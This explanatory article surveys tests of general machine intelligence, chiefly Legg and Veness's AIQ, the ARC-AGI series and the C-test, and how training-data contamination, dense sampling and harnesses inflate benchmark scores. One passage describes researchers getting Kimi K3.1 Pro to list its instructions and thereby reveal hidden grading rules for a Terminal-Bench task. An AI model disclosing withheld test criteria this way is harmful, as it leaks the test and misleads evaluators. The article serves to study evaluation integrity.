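# Tests of general machine intelligence built to resist training-data coverage: AIQ, ARC-AGI and other proposals

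## How training data distorts tests of general intelligence

Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what an AI system can do. Most benchmarks test one skill, such as school mathematics or fixing software bugs. A test of general machine intelligence is meant to measure more broadly how well a system copes with problems that nobody prepared it for. Proposals for such tests go back to the 1990s and include random computer programs, grid puzzles, small video games without instructions, and questions in languages with few speakers.

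All of them face the same difficulty. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from trillions of words of text and then from large collections of practice problems. When it answers a test question correctly, it may have adapted, meaning that it worked out a solution to a problem unlike those in its training. Or its training may have included tasks so similar to the question that it had little left to work out. Coverage is the extent to which a system's training included tasks close enough to the test tasks to make adaptation unnecessary.

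*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates the problem with two agents. If agent A's training data included material related to an IQ test and agent B's did not, A may outscore B on the test even if B is better at other things. The same problem affects comparisons over time, because newer models train on more data and their IQ scores could rise even if they had not improved at anything else.

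### Why a score of 90% can mean two things

Suppose that training covered a share c of a test's items and that the system always solves those. It solves each remaining item with probability g, its success rate where it has to adapt. Its expected score is then

S = c + (1 − c)g

and, turned round, g = (S − c)/(1 − c). Take a system that scores 90%. If c is 0.8, then g is 0.5, and the system fails half the problems that are new to it. If c is 0.2, then g is 0.875. If c is 0.9, g is zero and the whole score comes from coverage. Progress between versions is just as ambiguous. A model with g fixed at 0.5 climbs from 60% to 90% if its developer raises c from 0.2 to 0.8, though it handles new problems no better than before.

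Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, measured something close to c for one kind of coverage. They gave language models a few solved examples and a test question, then let the models keep writing past the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 91.21% on that test, but 17.21% when every reproduced item was marked wrong.

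The score fell that far largely because the remaining items were only 19.9% of the test. The model solved about 86% of them (17.21 out of 19.9), compared with about 92% of the reproduced items. The toy formula, which assumes that covered items are always solved, would have put g at 56%, which is much too low. But 86% probably overstates adaptation, because a model can have trained on an item without reciting it, or on similar problems. The adjusted score is best read as a floor, since it gives no credit for reproduced items that the model might have solved unaided. Even so, the adjustment changes how models rank. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points.

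Outsiders could run this probe because Baidu had published the model. The makers of closed models usually release neither the model nor its training data, so outsiders don't know c and can't solve for g.

### Contamination, dense sampling and familiarity

Coverage comes in several forms, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

**Contamination**, the narrowest form of distortion, occurs when the test items themselves, or near copies, are in the training data. This can happen without bad intent. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for models to fix, draws its material from public code repositories that many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try to elicit memorized material from other models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic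 and Google all reproduced reference fixes or exact problem details for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later noted that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better coding, training-data coverage, or both.

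Developers filter their training data to remove benchmark items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a typical method, which is to search the training documents for any run of eight consecutive units of text that also occurs in a benchmark and delete what matches. The search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. The report acknowledges that it cannot find paraphrased or translated items this way.

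Test items often have close equivalents in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach the same solution. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of these duplicates. MBPP also shows that the boundary between duplicates and ordinary code is blurred. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another version of that function, which programmers have written many times.

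**Dense sampling** means training a system on thousands or millions of tasks of the same type as those in the test, until any new one closely resembles a task it has practised. This doesn't require a copy of any test item. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, describes one method. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of that type and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The more densely the practice tasks cover the range of possible tasks, the less adaptation the test requires.

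Training a model on semantic duplicates of some test items can also raise its scores on the test's other items. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about written stories, into halves and trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but stayed flat on TrueDetective, a different test of detective-story reasoning. The researchers call this shallow generalisation. Generalisation is success on tasks that differ from those met in training, so the term means little unless the difference is specified. TrueDetective was poorly suited to detecting an improvement, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it and guessing yields about 24%.

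Results on other tests were mixed. Training on rewritten logic puzzles barely improved scores on ZebraLogic. Training on duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned some programming.

In a further run, the team tried to imitate natural conditions by mixing MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at their estimated natural rate, four per test item in every 10,000 examples. On items that had not been duplicated, these models finished 10 to 11 points more accurate than models trained without duplicates. However, the team duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the mixture. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

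**Familiarity with a whole domain** is the loosest form of training-data coverage: the system knows the subject, the question format and the kind of answer that earns marks. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination by individual samples from "biased overtraining" on the whole task. The second term covers both dense sampling and familiarity.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, controlled for task familiarity by giving every model the same short preparation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions of it that various groups had trained further to reason better. In the published figures, those versions led by 27 percentage points on average. To prepare, each model practised first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions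 without their answers, earning a reward whenever its response matched the majority of its own attempts. After this preparation, the lead nearly vanished, so most of the extra training had apparently taught the models how to take such tests. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output and kept an advantage.

Unfamiliarity with a test can hide a model's ability, just as familiarity can inflate its score. Wang and Heckel found that a language model at first scored poorly on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis. After the same preparation, without a separate set of training cases, its accuracy was comparable to doctors'.

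Some critics conclude that human-style tests reveal almost nothing about machines. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, use the bar exam as an example. A person who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding the exam demands carries over to the job. Riemer and Peter argue that for an AI system, the exam measures only performance on the exam. The experiments support a weaker claim, that a benchmark score alone does not show whether performance will carry over to another test. Carry-over was substantial from MBPP to HumanEval but undetectable from MuSR to TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a debunking, because they consider the gains confounded and only partly shallow.

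### What a hidden test set stops

The obvious defence is a hidden test set, whose tasks the organisers keep from developers. The set is fully private if the tasks never reach an outside model provider. It is semi-private if the organisers send the tasks to a company's servers during testing. They must do this to test a closed commercial model, but it carries some risk of a leak.

Hiding a test set doesn't help if the material is available elsewhere. Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, withholds its grading rules from the model during the test. The prompt for one task requests a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the grader checks.

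Keeping test items truly secret prevents contamination, because no one can train on items they don't have, but it doesn't prevent dense sampling. A test normally comes with public examples to show what the tasks look like, and a developer can use those to generate millions of similar tasks. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the generated tasks will cover them too. Secrecy also doesn't remove the advantage of familiarity, just as keeping a French exam secret doesn't remove the advantage of candidates who grew up speaking French.

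This appears to have happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. François Chollet designed their puzzles to test the ability to acquire new skills, which he distinguishes from skill at a task, and official scores come from private sets. Each puzzle is a grid of coloured cells, which a language model receives as a table of digits. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving one. Those are the correct colours in the ARC format, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. The model's training data must therefore have included a good deal of ARC material. This shows exposure to the format but leaves c unknown. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot quantify the effect or tell whether any developer intended it.

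They propose that later tests use hidden tasks that differ in kind from the public ones. Developers could still prepare for the general idea of the test, but the public examples would no longer show them what the private tasks are like.

### Work done after the question arrives

Training-data coverage is determined before the test, but a system has to adapt to a task through test-time computation, which is the reasoning, search or training it does after receiving the task. Systems use widely varying amounts of it. Chollet and colleagues report that, on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Some systems search through candidate programs until one reproduces the puzzle's worked examples. Others use test-time training, which adjusts their internal parameters on those few examples before they answer.

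In the toy model, all this raises g. It also exposes a simplification in the formula, which treats each item as either covered or uncovered, although closeness to the training data is a matter of degree. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's reasoning systems adapt only where the underlying model already knows enough about the domain. If they are right, coverage raises g as well as c, and no test can completely separate the two.

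Models are also usually tested inside a harness, software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. A good harness can add a lot of test-time computation. One built by the company Poetiq makes a model propose, check and revise its answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

The people who write a harness can also build coverage of a test into it. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses with three of its public games in view, then ran them on the full public set. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one on a variant of one game, but 0.0% either way on another game. The harness helped only when its designers' strategies happened to suit the game, so a score that relies on such strategies partly measures the designers' contribution.

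### Where uncovered tasks come from

Test designers have three main sources of tasks that training has probably not covered.

The most theoretical approach is to generate tasks mathematically. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues aim for a test that does not depend on human questions and expected answers. Such a test also needs a measure of difficulty that is independent of human opinion. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, the 1,000-digit string made by repeating 01 five hundred times has low complexity because one short line of code can print it. A record of 1,000 coin tosses is just as long but has high complexity, because it almost certainly has no pattern to exploit and the shortest program must therefore contain more or less the whole string.

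No method can compute this quantity exactly in every case. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require running every shorter candidate, but some of these never stop, and no procedure can always identify them in advance. Practical tests therefore use approximations.

Program length also depends on the reference machine, the programming language or abstract computer in which the program is written. Switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two, but that amount can be large compared with the complexity of a short object. In an example from Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), problems built on lists have short programs and count as simple on a machine like the language Lisp, while problems with logical rules count as simple on one like Prolog. The choice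 of machine matters for any test that gives simpler tasks more weight, as does universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent's ability as its expected reward over all computable environments.

A program can generate unlimited new tasks with little effort, which makes contamination easy to avoid. But if the generator is public, a developer can also run it and easily train a model on a dense sample of its tasks. Only the variety of those tasks then protects the test.

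Designing new tasks by hand and keeping them private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, gives more control over novelty. But it is slow and produces few tasks. ARC-AGI-3, for example, has 110 private games. The remaining option is to choose domains that people have written little about, such as rare languages or obscure programming languages. The scarcity of text directly limits training-data coverage, but it also makes failures harder to interpret, since a system may fail because it lacks basic vocabulary that it couldn't work out by reasoning.

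Several unrelated tests are called "AIQ". The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient of Legg and Veness scores agents on random programs. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) presents a framework that weighs existing tests by complexity and similarity. The AIQ Benchmark, from *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), imitates parts of a human IQ test. AI IQ, a separate project, is a website that assigns estimated human IQs to more than 50 language models, according to VentureBeat.

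## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient: scoring agents on random programs

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, scores an agent on thousands of small artificial environments, each run by a randomly generated computer program. It approximates universal intelligence, the theoretical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, presented AIQ at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the talk, mentions more than 1,000 environments and Legg's remark that much of the work had been done in the previous week. Legg and Joel Veness published the test in 2011.

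### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In chess, for example, the agent's moves are actions, the opponent's replies are observations, and a win brings a reward. The measure is

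Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action given everything that has happened so far, and μ is one environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Without this cap, one environment with enormous rewards could dominate the sum. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in μ, averaged over any chance events.

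K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so it halves with every additional bit. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After a few steps, an agent's experience is compatible with many environments that will behave differently later. The simplest of these count most towards the score, so an agent scores higher by acting as though it is in one of them.

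AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It predicts what will happen by considering all programs that fit its experience, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of future steps (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011). No computer can exactly run AIXI or calculate Υ.

### What the weighting does to a score

Suppose that there are only three environments, whose shortest programs have 2, 5 and 10 bits.

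| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1/4, or 0.25. Agent B scores 0.8/4 + 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.232. A wins, although it scores zero in two of the three environments. A plain average would put B far ahead, at 0.93 to A's 0.33. The two harder environments have a combined weight of only 0.032, so B would need to earn more than 0.87 in the simplest one to overtake A.

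The example exaggerates the effect because it allows only one environment per length. The full measure includes many more long programs than short ones, which partly offsets the small weight of each long program.

### From the formula to a runnable test

Legg and Veness replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. They generate a program bit by bit until it ends, use it as an environment, let the agent act in it, and repeat. Any particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the sampling itself does the weighting. In 1,024 draws, the 2-bit program from the example would appear about 256 times, the 5-bit program 32 times and the 10-bit program once. The agent's AIQ is then a plain average over the N sampled programs:

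AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that the agent earned in a single trial with program pᵢ.

This changes the weighting slightly. If several programs produce the same environment, all of them add to its weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest. The shortest program still contributes the most. Testers don't have to search for it, but they know only the length of one program that produces the environment, not the environment's true complexity.

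The reference machine is a version of BF, a minimal programming language by Urban Müller. BF has eight one-character instructions, which move a pointer along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. Because BF has so few symbols, random strings of them readily form programs. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments could involve chance.

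In the default version, each cell holds one of five symbols. At every step, the test places the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. The two-character program `,.` reads the latest action and writes it out as the reward. An agent here earns +100 whenever it picks the highest of the five actions, which it can discover by trying each action once. Longer programs can make the reward depend on earlier actions, loops and chance. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols dull, but they could not understand many of those with 30.

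Each trial lasts a fixed number of steps, and the reward from every step counts equally. Many reinforcement-learning researchers instead discount later rewards, which keeps the total finite. Legg and Veness decided against discounting because it would give the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned the most.

Because some random programs never stop, the test allows 1,000 computing steps per turn and discards any program that exceeds the limit. It also ends the turn when a program tries to write more output than needed. Under these rules, about 90% of programs finish in time. The test removes pointless code, such as adding one and then subtracting one. It also discards programs with no read instruction, which can't respond to the agent, and programs with no write instruction, which can't issue a reward.

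With these exclusions, AIQ estimates performance on programs that run quickly, a narrower class than the one in the definition of Υ. The limit seems to matter little, since raising it had no measurable effect on the scores.

An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all the program's rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested this baseline in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), which proposed an "anytime" intelligence test.

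The reversal also lowers the highest achievable score. If a program gives the same rewards whatever the agent does, its normal and reversed versions cancel out, and it contributes zero to every agent's average. If 30% of the programs were like this, even a perfect agent could not score above 70. An AIQ of 50 therefore doesn't mean that an agent is halfway to the highest achievable score.

### How to get precise scores from fewer runs

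Random sampling is slow, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness sped up testing roughly tenfold by running trials on several processor cores at once, then used statistical techniques to get more precise estimates from the same number of runs.

Stratified sampling was the most effective, giving roughly a fourfold improvement. The test groups programs by length and by patterns in their code, then runs more programs from the groups in which the agent's scores vary most. Each group's average still counts in proportion to how common its programs are. For one agent, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the distribution but only 20% of the runs, and their results were still weighted at almost 40% of the score.

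To compare two agents, the testers run both on the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. For scores X and Y, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Two versions of one agent tend to do well on the same programs, so their scores have positive covariance, which makes the comparison more precise. The test also runs every program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed rewards, so that lucky and unlucky payoffs tend to balance. For most agents, this improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5.

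### The agents and their scores

Legg and Veness tested six agents of increasing sophistication. Random picks actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action, ignores observations, and usually chooses the best action so far. Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. Q(λ) also passes credit back to the actions leading up to a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

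Legg and Veness sampled 10,000 programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time. Random scored zero. On their chart, the other agents score between 35 and 60 at the best settings the researchers could find. In trials of 100,000 steps, the ranking from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI, as the researchers had expected. Scores fell in shorter trials because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI also dropped in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

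A second experiment varied the power of MC-AIXI. The agent's score rose steadily as it simulated more futures before each action. A larger model of the environment also helped at first, but the gains seemed to level off at a context depth of 8, where the model uses only a short stretch of the recent past.

The six agents ranked as expected, which is some evidence that the test measures what Legg and Veness intended. But all six are simple by today's standards, and a test could rank them correctly without being able to distinguish between more capable systems.

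### Vadinský's reproduction

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly generated programs. The table shows how much each agent's best score differed from the original, in AIQ points, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
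| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler learning agents came within about a point of their original scores, and the ranking by best score stayed the same. MC-AIXI's results differed more, possibly because Legg and Veness had not published the settings they used for it.

Vadinský ran MC-AIXI in 840 configurations to find out how much the settings matter. In trials of 100,000 steps, the configurations averaged 47.5. The worst group averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. Configurations that planned only one step ahead scored about ten points lower, on average, than those that planned further. This one agent's scores varied about as much as the whole range of Legg and Veness's chart. A single AIQ figure means little unless the testers state how thoroughly they tuned the agent.

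Vadinský also tested environments with different numbers of symbols per cell. Scores with 20 symbols differed significantly from those with fewer, and the ranking of the agents changed, whereas Legg and Veness had reported qualitatively similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. Every agent except Freq did worse as the number of possible actions grew, and MC-AIXI's scores fell the most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol version.

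By contrast, giving the agents two or three observation symbols per step instead of one did not significantly change average scores. This agrees with the original findings, but it doesn't show how much the agents need observations. Freq ignores them and still scores well above zero.

Vadinský's full study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but has several limits as a general method. The test is sensitive to its settings, and the small gaps between agents' scores suggest that its environments are not complex enough.

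### Does the choice of programming language decide the winner?

The weights depend on the reference machine because they come from program lengths. Changing the machine can alter an object's Kolmogorov complexity only by a limited amount, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no comparable limit applies to intelligence scores.

One of their proofs needs only a single specially designed environment. AIXI, as defined for an ordinary reference machine, has some first action, say "left". The environment never gives any reward to an agent that starts with "left", and always gives the maximum reward to an agent that starts with something else. They then choose a new reference machine on which this environment has 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with "right" and then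 acts at random scores at least 0.999.

The rigged machine need not be very different from the ordinary one. Adding ten bits to the program of every other environment cuts its weight to about a thousandth, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten bits hardly matter when describing a long text, but here they are enough to give the best agent nearly the lowest score.

Leike and Hutter also built a "dogmatic prior". It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. A version of AIXI with this prior obeys the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it obeys, it never finds out whether breaking the rule would really end the rewards. Leike and Hutter used this construction to prove that for any reference machine, some version of AIXI scores close to the minimum. They also proved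 that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone must then choose the standard machine.

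Legg and Veness had already called this perhaps the most worrying problem with universal intelligence. They offered an empirical defence: BF was the first and only machine they tried, and it ranked the agents sensibly, which would be surprising if most simple machines gave absurd results. They acknowledged that this was a single data point. Vadinský's experiment with 20 symbols weakens the defence, because a modest change to BF altered the ranking even though it wasn't designed to do so. AIQ can still be useful for comparing agents on BF with fixed settings, but the theorems rule out reading the result as a measure of intelligence independent of that choice.

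### Simple environments and unlimited computing

Even on a reasonable machine, the measure strongly favours simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines an agent's score. An agent could therefore far outperform its rivals in almost all environments without scoring much higher.

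Part of the answer is that 100 bits is not very simple, since there are about 10^30 strings of that length and programs that short can produce intricate behaviour. Any weighting with a finite total must also give negligible weight to most of an infinite set. Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more made up a significant part of their sample.

A long program doesn't necessarily pose a problem worth solving, however. Vadinský found that some of the generated programs give rewards purely by chance, some provide no observation, and some overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. Such programs use computing time but reveal little or nothing about the agent. Testers can filter them out, but each filter adds a human decision about what intelligence should involve, and the original definition was meant to avoid such decisions.

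The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Υ counts only rewards, so an agent that thinks for a century before each action scores the same as one that reaches the same decision in a millisecond. This is why AIXI, which has unlimited computation, ranks highest. The practical test has the same problem, since MC-AIXI used much more computation than its rivals to take the lead in long trials.

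Vadinský proposed extending the test with ideas from a 2010 critique by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. One of Goertzel's alternative measures adjusts performance for the computing resources used. Simply dividing the score by computing time would favour very fast agents such as Freq, even where a slower agent solves problems that Freq can't. Reporting the score and computing time separately avoids this, but no longer yields a single ranking.

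### Coverage, and what a language model would face

The agents in the original study had no training data, so coverage in the usual sense was hardly an issue. Each agent had to learn an unfamiliar environment from its own actions and rewards. However, the researchers chose the agent settings that scored best on the test. If Vadinský's explanation for the results with 20 symbols is right, this tuning made the agents look more general than they were.

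The definition of universal intelligence doesn't exclude preparation either. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can get as close as desired to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first actions in a lookup table, as long as later rewards count for little. The table would be enormous, since five possible rewards and five possible observations per step allow about 95 trillion different histories in ten steps. Nobody has a general method for filling it in, because AIXI is incomputable. Still, the result shows that Υ measures how well an agent performs, regardless of whether it worked out its actions or had them stored in advance.

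Legg and Veness mention preparation as a partial answer to the reference-machine problem. They argue that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if they could first train on samples from the test. This remedy is awkward for a test meant to resist coverage, because such training is dense sampling from the test's own generator.

Later researchers have applied AIQ to more modern agents. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two neural-network agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training time, but they differed widely in short trials, where the two neural-network agents started lower and Proximal Policy Optimisation learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. Scores in short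 trials may therefore distinguish such agents better than final scores do. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

These are all reinforcement-learning agents. Testing a large language model the same way would be expensive, since 10,000 programs of 100,000 steps each require a billion decisions. Even 1,000 programs of 1,000 steps each require a million. A cheaper test would need much shorter trials, and its scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

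Training-data coverage would also become a serious concern, because Legg and Veness released their code and a developer could train a model on a dense sample of BF environments. The model could learn which patterns of reward are common in short BF programs and which actions are worth trying first. Testers could respond by switching to an undisclosed language, but that would change the reference machine and possibly the agents' ranking.

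## The C-test and the anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence. The test also relies on program length, but uses it to grade the difficulty of each question. The test-taker sees the start of a sequence of letters and has to supply the next letter. One of the easier items is a, d, g, j. The answer is m, because each letter comes three places after the one before.

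### Calculating the difficulty of a letter sequence

Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, the C-test uses a variant by Leonid Levin, known as Kt, which adds running time to program length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p) }

The minimum is taken over every program p that prints the sequence x, where l(p) is the program's length in bits and time(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose one program for a sequence has 20 bits and needs 1,024 steps, while another has 24 bits and needs 16. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 and 24 + 4 = 28, so the longer but faster program gives the minimum.

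Including time makes the quantity computable. Once a tester has found a program with a value of 28, any program with a lower value must be shorter than 28 bits and finish in fewer than 2^28 steps. The tester can run every candidate up to that limit and ignore any that haven't finished.

On the machine that the C-test uses, the sequence a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, whose next letter is g, has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between two sequences, one moving backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). A program that prints it has to keep track of two positions, so it is longer than a program that prints the first sequence.

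Sequence puzzles often have more than one defensible answer. After a, b, d, the next letter could be g if the gaps grow by one each time, or h if they double. The C-test therefore includes a sequence only if no other pattern of similar complexity explains all its letters. This also makes the correct answer depend less on the choice of reference machine, since a small change in program lengths is less likely to make a different answer the simplest.

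Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives the scoring rule as

I = Σ h^e × (share of items solved at difficulty h)

The tester chooses the exponent e. If e is 0, every level counts equally, and if e is 1, level 14 counts twice as much as level 7. Under the weighting in universal intelligence, an item at level 14 would instead count 1/128 as much as one at level 7.

The items ranged in calculated difficulty from 7 to 14, because the designers found anything below 7 trivial and anything above 14 very hard. When they gave the test to people, success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, which is notable because the difficulty came from a formula and not from earlier test-takers' mistakes. People's scores also correlated strongly with their results on an IQ test, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the experimental procedure amateur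 and note that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ too.

### A 960-line program that passed IQ tests

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe presented a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words.

The program relied on IQ tests reusing a few question formats. For number and letter sequences, it checked a list of likely rules, such as constant steps, repeated multiplication, squares, cubes and Fibonacci sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. It used the word list to find a prefix or suffix that would complete several words. It had no method for other formats, such as picture puzzles or finding the odd one out, so the researchers gave it the score expected from guessing on those questions.

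Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the program could also score slightly better than people on C-tests, and that it solved some items of high calculated difficulty. They describe this as a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan. Keeping the items secret would not have helped, because the program passed tests it had never seen. Its programmers had built in the rules that questions in this format tend to use. A sequence that needs a long program on a general-purpose machine may need only a very short one on a machine with the right rule built in.

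The result did not discredit calculated difficulty itself. Psychologists usually rate an item by how many people get it right, but there is no standard population of machines, and a programmer can easily write a machine that solves hard items and fails easy ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also rejected keeping only the IQ questions that machines can't answer. Those questions would need replacing as technology improved, and they would show how people differ from current machines without necessarily measuring intelligence.

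### What an interactive test needs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the anytime intelligence test in 2010. They wanted a single test that would work for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed, and give a score whenever the tester stopped it. The test replaces the C-test's sequences with interactive environments like those used to define universal intelligence. Solving a sequence mainly requires finding a pattern, whereas an interactive task also requires planning how to use the pattern.

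Many randomly generated environments would waste testing time, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow only reward-sensitive ones, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes environments with dead ends, where nothing the agent does matters. Draughts fails because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but it could pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

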